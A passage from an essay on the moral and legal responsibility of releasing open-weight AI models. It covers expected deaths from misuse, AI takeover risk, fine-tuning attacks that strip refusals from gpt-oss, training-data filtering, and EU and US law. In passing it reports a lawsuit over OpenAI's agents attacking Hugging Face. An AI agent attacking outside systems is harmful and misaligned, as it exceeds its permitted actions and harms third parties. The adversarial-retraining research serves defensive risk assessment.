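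Greenblatt put the deaths from COVID-19 at about 30 million and thought open weights would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 expected deaths a year. To reach 100,000 from pandemics of that size, the increase would need to be about 0.33%, although deadlier pandemics could make up some of the difference. He stressed that the estimate was very uncertain because it depends on how many reasonably competent bioterrorists there are. One reader objected that terrorists already have many cheap ways to do great damage and rarely use them. Greenblatt agreed that potential bioterrorists are few, but replied that a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to produce probabilities this low.

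He nevertheless thought that the benefits of releasing such models probably outweighed the deaths. He worried most that far more powerful AI systems might later take control from humanity, and put the chance of this at roughly 30%. He put expected deaths from this and other AI-related causes at perhaps 20% of the population. Like EleutherAI, he thought open weights could reduce the danger by helping outside safety researchers. He also thought open weights would make the public more aware of what AI can do.

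Twenty percent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths, so open weights would make up for a year's 100,000 deaths if they reduced that toll by one part in 16,000. But this conclusion is fragile, because an increase of the same size, perhaps from helping more groups to build powerful systems, would add another 100,000 deaths. The answer depends mostly on whether open weights make a takeover more or less likely, and there is little evidence on this. Another reader pointed out that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and preferred much smaller ones. Greenblatt conceded that further open releases might make almost no difference to safety.

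The novice trial came later and included Claude Opus 4, the model that had prompted the post. The results suggest that models of that generation may not have helped amateurs as much as Greenblatt assumed. If so, releasing their weights would have led to fewer deaths.

Greenblatt did not recommend such releases. He called the deaths "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and thought it would be aggressive for a company to impose that harm without a decision by an impartial and legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly. He also thought open weights would probably become harmful on balance once models could make AI research progress about 1.5 times as fast, or could copy themselves and keep running without human help.

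## How the form of release changes what a developer answers for

Greenblatt compared open weights with closed models that have good safeguards, because a developer can keep its safeguards in place only on a model it hosts. The form of release also affects what else the developer can do about misuse.

| What the developer can do | Withheld model | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
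| See misuse | Only its own staff can misuse the model, unless somebody steals it | It can check requests, but may not recognise misuse | It can't see what people do with their own copies |
| Refuse a user | It refuses everyone outside the company | It can close an account, but the person may open another | It can screen people before they download the model, if at all |
| Correct the model | Yes | Yes, for all users at once | It can publish a new version, but people can keep the old one |
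| Withdraw the model | Nobody outside has it | Yes | No |

A developer that hosts its model can find and disrupt misuse even by quite capable opponents. OpenAI (2024) told a US government agency that it had worked with Microsoft to find and disrupt several groups of state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. If OpenAI had published the weights, the hackers could have run the models without an account.

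Approving people before they download the weights gives a developer much less control than hosting the model because, as Solaiman notes, researchers who know each other may well share the files. Users of a hosted model can share passwords too, but a host that finds out can cancel them. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the safeguards the developer trained into the model.

### Does giving up control reduce responsibility?

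Most people think that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If we apply this principle to each case of misuse as it happens, we get the strange result that a company could escape blame by publishing its model's weights. Suppose that one developer hosts a model, another publishes the weights of an identical one, and 100 gangs use each model to write begging letters. The host finds 40 of its gangs and closes their accounts. It could perhaps have found the other 60, so it seems to answer for them. The publisher could not have stopped any of its 100 gangs, so it seems to answer for none. The host would then be more to blame than the publisher, even though only the host stopped any gangs.

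A company that hosts its model and can catch gangs in general may still have had no way to catch these 60, whose requests may have looked like those of an honest charity. It owes its users' potential victims a reasonable effort, which includes looking for suspicious patterns and acting on complaints. If it made that effort, it is not to blame for the gangs it missed, but if it ignored a well-founded complaint about one gang, it shares the blame for what that gang did next.

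A developer's responsibility is harder to judge after it publishes a model's weights, because it can no longer control how people use them. When someone says they had no control, philosophers have a standard reply called "tracing", which John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza discuss in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). We can hold someone responsible for something they could not control at the time if we can trace it to an earlier moment when they did have control. A drunk driver who hits a pedestrian may have been unable to brake in time, but we still blame him because he was sober when he started drinking and knew he would drive home. For a developer, the earlier moment is the decision to publish the weights.

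Tracing works only if the person could foresee the result. In *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), Manuel Vargas imagines Jeff, who makes himself into a jerk as a teenager because jerks seem popular with girls. Years later, as a manager, he lays off employees rudely and hurtfully, which he could hardly have foreseen at 15. Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in *The Truth about Tracing* (2009) that Jeff did not need to foresee those layoffs, only that he would treat somebody badly. Likewise, a developer needs to foresee only that people will use its model for fraud, not each particular scheme. It has a better excuse for a kind of misuse that no reasonable tester would have thought of before release.

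Unlike the driver, who hits the pedestrian himself, the publisher is connected to the pensioner's loss only through a swindler who acts freely. Tracing therefore only takes away an excuse, leaving the publisher answerable for its decision to publish but not guilty of the fraud.

The developer's decision to give up control of the model may have been perfectly reasonable. Every author gives up control of a book, and the author of a bestseller can foresee that a few readers will do something terrible with what they learn. Nobody compares such an author to a drunk driver. The driver is at fault because he put other people in serious danger for a small pleasure when he could have taken a taxi, not simply because he gave up control.

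A company that hosts a model can monitor its users and cut off their access, which is a respectable reason to prefer open weights. A publisher with similar power over its readers might prevent a few crimes, but most readers would hate it. In 2009 Amazon remotely deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from customers' Kindles because the seller had no right to sell them. Customers were furious, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, apologised.

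A developer that releases a model's weights, like an author who publishes a book, can't control how people use what it has released. We would still blame an author who printed working instructions for a nerve gas, because the author could have left them out. A developer usually has another option that authors lack, which is to keep the weights and let people use the model on the developer's own computers. That allows most uses, but some customers can't send out their private data and some researchers need the weights.

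How much a developer answers for after publishing a model therefore depends on how dangerous the model is, whether the developer could reasonably have kept control of it, and what precautions it took. Publishing a model like Gopher would be closer to publishing the book, while publishing one with the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, without giving anyone time to repair their software, would be closer to driving drunk.

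### Why the publisher has more to do before release

A developer that hosts its model can take some precautions after release, when it has seen how people use the model. A developer that publishes the model's weights has to take nearly all of its precautions beforehand, and should be willing to spend more on them.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model has a 10% chance of containing a weakness that lets fraudsters steal $500,000 a month. A developer that hosts the model would notice and fix the weakness within two months, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 2 × $500,000 = $100,000. If the developer instead publishes the model for others to copy, people keep using the faulty copies for two years, and the expected loss is 0.1 × 24 × $500,000 = $1.2 million. A test that would reliably find the weakness in time to fix it before release is therefore worth up to $100,000 in the host's case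 and $1.2 million in the publisher's. If the test costs $300,000, the host can reasonably skip it, but the publisher can't.

### Attacking one's own model

Developers of open-weight models have often judged safety by the share of dangerous requests a model refuses. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker will retrain. They tried to make the larger of the two gpt-oss models as dangerous as they could before OpenAI released it in August 2025.

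The researchers imagined an attacker with skilled staff and millions of dollars to spend on computing, who could retrain the model but could not build one as good from scratch. They rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, and it did no worse on a general science test. They also trained it for biology, giving it a web browser and practice material that included laboratory procedures with errors inserted by another OpenAI model.

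The retrained gpt-oss beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on a test of practical biological know-how but did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained model was also worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 with a browser.

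Training on 264 hacking puzzles barely helped. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks. Most failures had little to do with hacking itself. For example, the model gave up on promising approaches too soon or wasted time on slow commands.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach the High level in biology, chemistry or hacking. OpenAI also found that, on most biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. These findings were much better evidence than OpenAI had about GPT-2 in 2019, and they gave the company a good reason to publish.

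The tests still can't prove that gpt-oss is safe. Wallace and colleagues admit that they might have made the model more capable with better tools, more training data, or the dangerous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also compared their retrained model with rival open-weight models that they had not retrained, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.

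Attackers also gain an advantage over time when a model's weights are public. When somebody discovers a better way to bring out a model's abilities, a developer that hosts the model can repeat its tests and add a safeguard. OpenAI can repeat its tests on gpt-oss, but it can't add a safeguard to the copies people already have, so its August 2025 test results have to cover everything people will learn to do with those copies.

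If a developer compares each new model only with its open-weight rivals, small increases can add up, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. OpenAI's step-by-step comparison of GPT-2 versions had the same weakness, but this time OpenAI also had a fixed limit, the High level.

Few developers could afford such thorough tests. OpenAI suggested in 2024 that only developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more should have to test for catastrophic risks, because the tests could use up much of a small project's budget. That made sense when only expensive models were capable enough to worry about, but it makes less sense as training gets cheaper.

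### Leaving dangerous text out of the training data

OpenAI had removed hazardous material from gpt-oss's training text and roughly halved the data from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found, rather discouragingly, that gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not made the same reduction.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, got much better results by trying to remove nearly everything on the subject. The idea came from Stella Biderman, the director of EleutherAI, where several of the researchers worked. EleutherAI had argued for free release in 2021 and was now trying to make it safer.

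Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. A program searched the training text for a list of terms such as "pathogen" and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded all the flagged documents, which made up between 8% and 9% of the total. In a milder version, a classifier checked the documents flagged in the text for the last phase of training and let the harmless ones back in. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing that went into training.

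To measure the effect without handling dangerous facts, they used a multiple-choice test of related but harmless knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, where guessing should give 25%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models scored no better than chance on the harder version, and their general abilities did not noticeably suffer.

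O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by training them on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of this training, whereas a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards that a developer adds after the main training. Retraining on harmless encyclopedia articles also weakened one of these later safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

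The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, so a patient attacker could continue for much longer. O'Brien and colleagues think that suitable text would be harder to obtain than computing power. The harmless test and training material they used cost its makers more than $200,000, and dangerous material would require more expertise.

A newer method increases the amount of text the attack requires. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the training text and also trained the model to do badly on the unwanted subject while it learned everything else. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for that subject. With a model of one billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone to reach an unfiltered model's level. A model of that size is small, and nobody knows whether the advantage would hold for one as large as Gopher.

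A filtered model can also use information that a user gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their models a scientific abstract that contained the answer, the models answered well. Circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's processing of harmful subjects, could prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. The model gives less help to someone who can find the right papers, though, because that person has already done part of the work.

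Filtering training data seems to work for precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it doesn't work for general tendencies such as abusiveness. It would do very little to stop a model from writing begging letters, because a model can learn to write persuasively from almost any novel, advertisement or speech. Knowledge of hacking is also difficult to filter out, since people need much the same knowledge to repair a flaw as to exploit it.

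The evidence from working biological models is less clear. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) discusses Evo 2, a model of DNA whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Other researchers improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities by training it on those genomes. But no unfiltered Evo 2 exists for comparison, so we can't tell how much protection the filter gave.

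Filtering also hinders honest users, since a vaccine researcher may need the material the developer removed. For closed models, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests giving the public a filtered version and trusted users a complete one, which the developer could make by training the filtered model on the removed material. For an open release, a developer could publish the filtered model's weights and host the complete model for approved researchers. *Position* (2026), a paper about how safety methods could help censors, warns that someone could use the same filters to remove historical events or unwelcome opinions. Outsiders should therefore be able to find out what kinds of text a developer removed, even if the developer keeps the documents private.

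### Documentation and licence terms

Good documentation takes a developer little effort and mainly helps well-meaning users. According to Özcan and colleagues, the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models encourages developers of open-weight models to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and telling users about the risks. Users who adapt a model for harmless work can accidentally weaken its safety training, and standard tests may not reveal the damage. A warning gives these users a reason to test the model again, but someone planning fraud is likely to ignore it.

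Licence terms that forbid fraud or military work have a similar limit, because they won't deter a criminal who is already breaking the law. Identifiable institutions may ignore them too. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that people in China used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibits.

A developer can still sue a company that breaks its licence, or ask a website to remove a harmful version of the model. Prohibiting a use also shows that the developer did not consent to it. But a developer that published a dangerous model without testing it can't make up for this by forbidding dangerous uses in the licence.

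### European rules

Some rules in the European Union's AI Act depend on how a model is released. Under Article 53, a company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. If the company releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, it is exempt from providing the technical documentation and the information for businesses. It must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary.

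The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes such risk if a developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train the model, and the Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer. The developer then has to test the model against attack, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, whether or not it publishes the weights.

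Gopher would fall below this threshold. DeepMind trained its 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × (2.8 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 5 × 10^23 operations. That meets the Commission's usual criterion of 10^23 for a general-purpose model but is only a twentieth of the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. If DeepMind released Gopher in Europe today under an open-source licence, it would probably qualify for the exemption. Llama 3.1 405B would not qualify, because Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train it.

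Under the EU's AI Act, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original, and then only for the modification. If the original amount is unknown, the limit is a third of 10^23 operations, or a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*. Retraining Gopher on 300 million tokens, about as many as O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack, would take a thousandth of the original computing. Someone who retrained it this way to commit fraud would therefore not take on the Act's duties for developers, though laws against fraud would still apply.

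These duties began on 2 August 2025, and all are in force in December 2026. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, explains that the law left the duties for general-purpose models in place and strengthened the European AI Office's powers to enforce them.

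Another European law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), requires manufacturers to compensate people for certain kinds of damage caused by defective products, even if the manufacturer was not careless. It covers products put on the market after 8 December 2026. The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, treat AI systems as products but not information, so the rules don't apply to the contents of an e-book. The directive thus separates software from books, as the moral argument does. A court may still have to decide whether a bare file of weights is more like software or a book, because the recitals also count "the mere source code of software" as information.

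Under the directive, a manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates. A host can always supply them, so it may be liable if it fails to provide an update that users need for safety. Once a manufacturer gives up control, a court considers how safe the product was at that moment. A publisher would therefore answer for the condition of the weights at release, which is close to the tracing argument's conclusion. But a publisher can still post a corrected version, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as keeping control when nobody has to download it.

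A manufacturer can't reduce its liability by showing that someone else's act also contributed to the damage. But the victim must first show that the product was defective, and a model isn't defective merely because a criminal used it. The directive excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exclusion would probably cover a group of volunteers like EleutherAI, but perhaps not a company that gives away weights to sell chips or hosting.

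The pensioners in our example would get nothing under the directive if they had lost only money. It covers death, injury, and damage to property and private data, but its recitals exclude purely financial loss.

### American law

In the United States, a victim would usually have to rely on negligence law, which state courts have developed mostly case by case. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) summarises the rule about other people's crimes. Someone whose carelessness gave a criminal an opportunity is usually not liable for the harm a deliberate crime causes, unless they should have realised that someone might take the opportunity. The crime is also no defence if the likelihood of such a crime is what made their conduct careless.

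Under this rule, a court could examine everything a host did during the misuse, including how it handled complaints. For a publisher, the court would look mainly at the decision to release the model and the precautions taken beforehand.

A victim would probably find it harder to win against a publisher than against a host. She would have to show which model the swindler used, and a court can order a host to hand over any records it has of his requests, while a publisher has none. She would normally also have to show that she would not have lost her money if the developer had been careful, and a publisher could answer that the swindler would have downloaded another model instead. Many American courts are also reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss in a negligence case.

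A host's ability to remove users doesn't automatically make it liable for what they do. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court decided that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by failing to remove Islamic State supporters from their services. That case was about aiding and abetting under an anti-terrorism law, so a negligence claim against an AI company could turn out differently, especially because its model generates the text itself.

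American courts have usually protected publishers of books. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia by two mushroom hunters who had relied on it, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software might be one. In 1997 another appeals court allowed a case to proceed against the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual that a contract killer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for that stage of the case, that it intended to help criminals. Few developers who publish weights would have that intent.

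Several states are now testing in court how much a host must do. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following an earlier suit by Florida (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, although the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". Most of these allegations concern harm to users rather than misuse against other people, but they rest on how the company presented and ran a service over time. If OpenAI had only published the model's weights, there would be much less such conduct to examine.

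California filed a separate suit in November over the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents. No outsider misused the model in that case, so OpenAI can't blame someone else's free choice.

Congress has considered a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would treat hosted models differently from open-weight ones. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who summarized the bill in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026) after a quick reading, large AI companies would have to be able to shut down a model or cut off its customers in an emergency, and could face fines of around $20 million a day. The bill would apply only to hosted models, since nobody can switch off copies that other people hold. Mowshowitz supports it but notes that open-weight models get special treatment because they are unsafe in this respect.

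Representatives also introduced the FRONTIER Act, a broader bill on safety plans, reports and incidents. Some advocates of open models fear that a regulator could later lower the bill's thresholds so that it covers those models too. Mowshowitz replied that no law can both deal with catastrophic risks and let people publish any model, whatever it can do.

### Where the law and the moral argument part

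It makes sense for the Kill Switch bill to cover only companies that can comply with it. But if lawmakers put duties on hosts and nothing comparable on publishers, a company can avoid the duties by giving up control of its model, which is not a valid excuse under the tracing argument. Lawmakers could require publishers to take steps that are still possible for them, such as running worst-case tests before release. The AI Act does this for models with systemic risk.

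Below that level, the Act's exemption conflicts with the moral argument. A publisher has more reason than a host to test its model before release and document the results, but the Act exempts the publisher from technical documentation. The exemption has a practical justification, since volunteers could not manage much paperwork and outsiders can examine the weights themselves. The exemption is reasonable for a model like Gopher, but less so for a small model that is unusually good at biology.

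Open-weight models can also become steadily more dangerous without losing the exemption, unless the Commission lowers the threshold or designates them individually. If the computing needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues roughly estimated, a model equal to one that took 10^25 operations to train in 2024 would take about 3 × 10^23 two years later.

American negligence law also gives more weight to replaceability than the moral argument does. If ten companies carelessly publish equally useful models, each can argue that the swindler would have used one of the other nine. Courts make some exceptions when several causes would each have been enough to cause the harm, as when two fires merge and burn down a house, but the nine models the swindler didn't use are more like fires that never reached the house. Morally, each company is still to blame for its carelessness,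 even if the victim can't collect from any of them.

European product law can hold a company liable even when it has done nothing morally wrong. A company that tested its model thoroughly and had no reason to suspect a defect may still have to pay for an injury the defect caused, unless it can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available. The Product Liability Directive puts the cost on the company that sold the product because somebody has to bear it, and the injured person is usually less able to.
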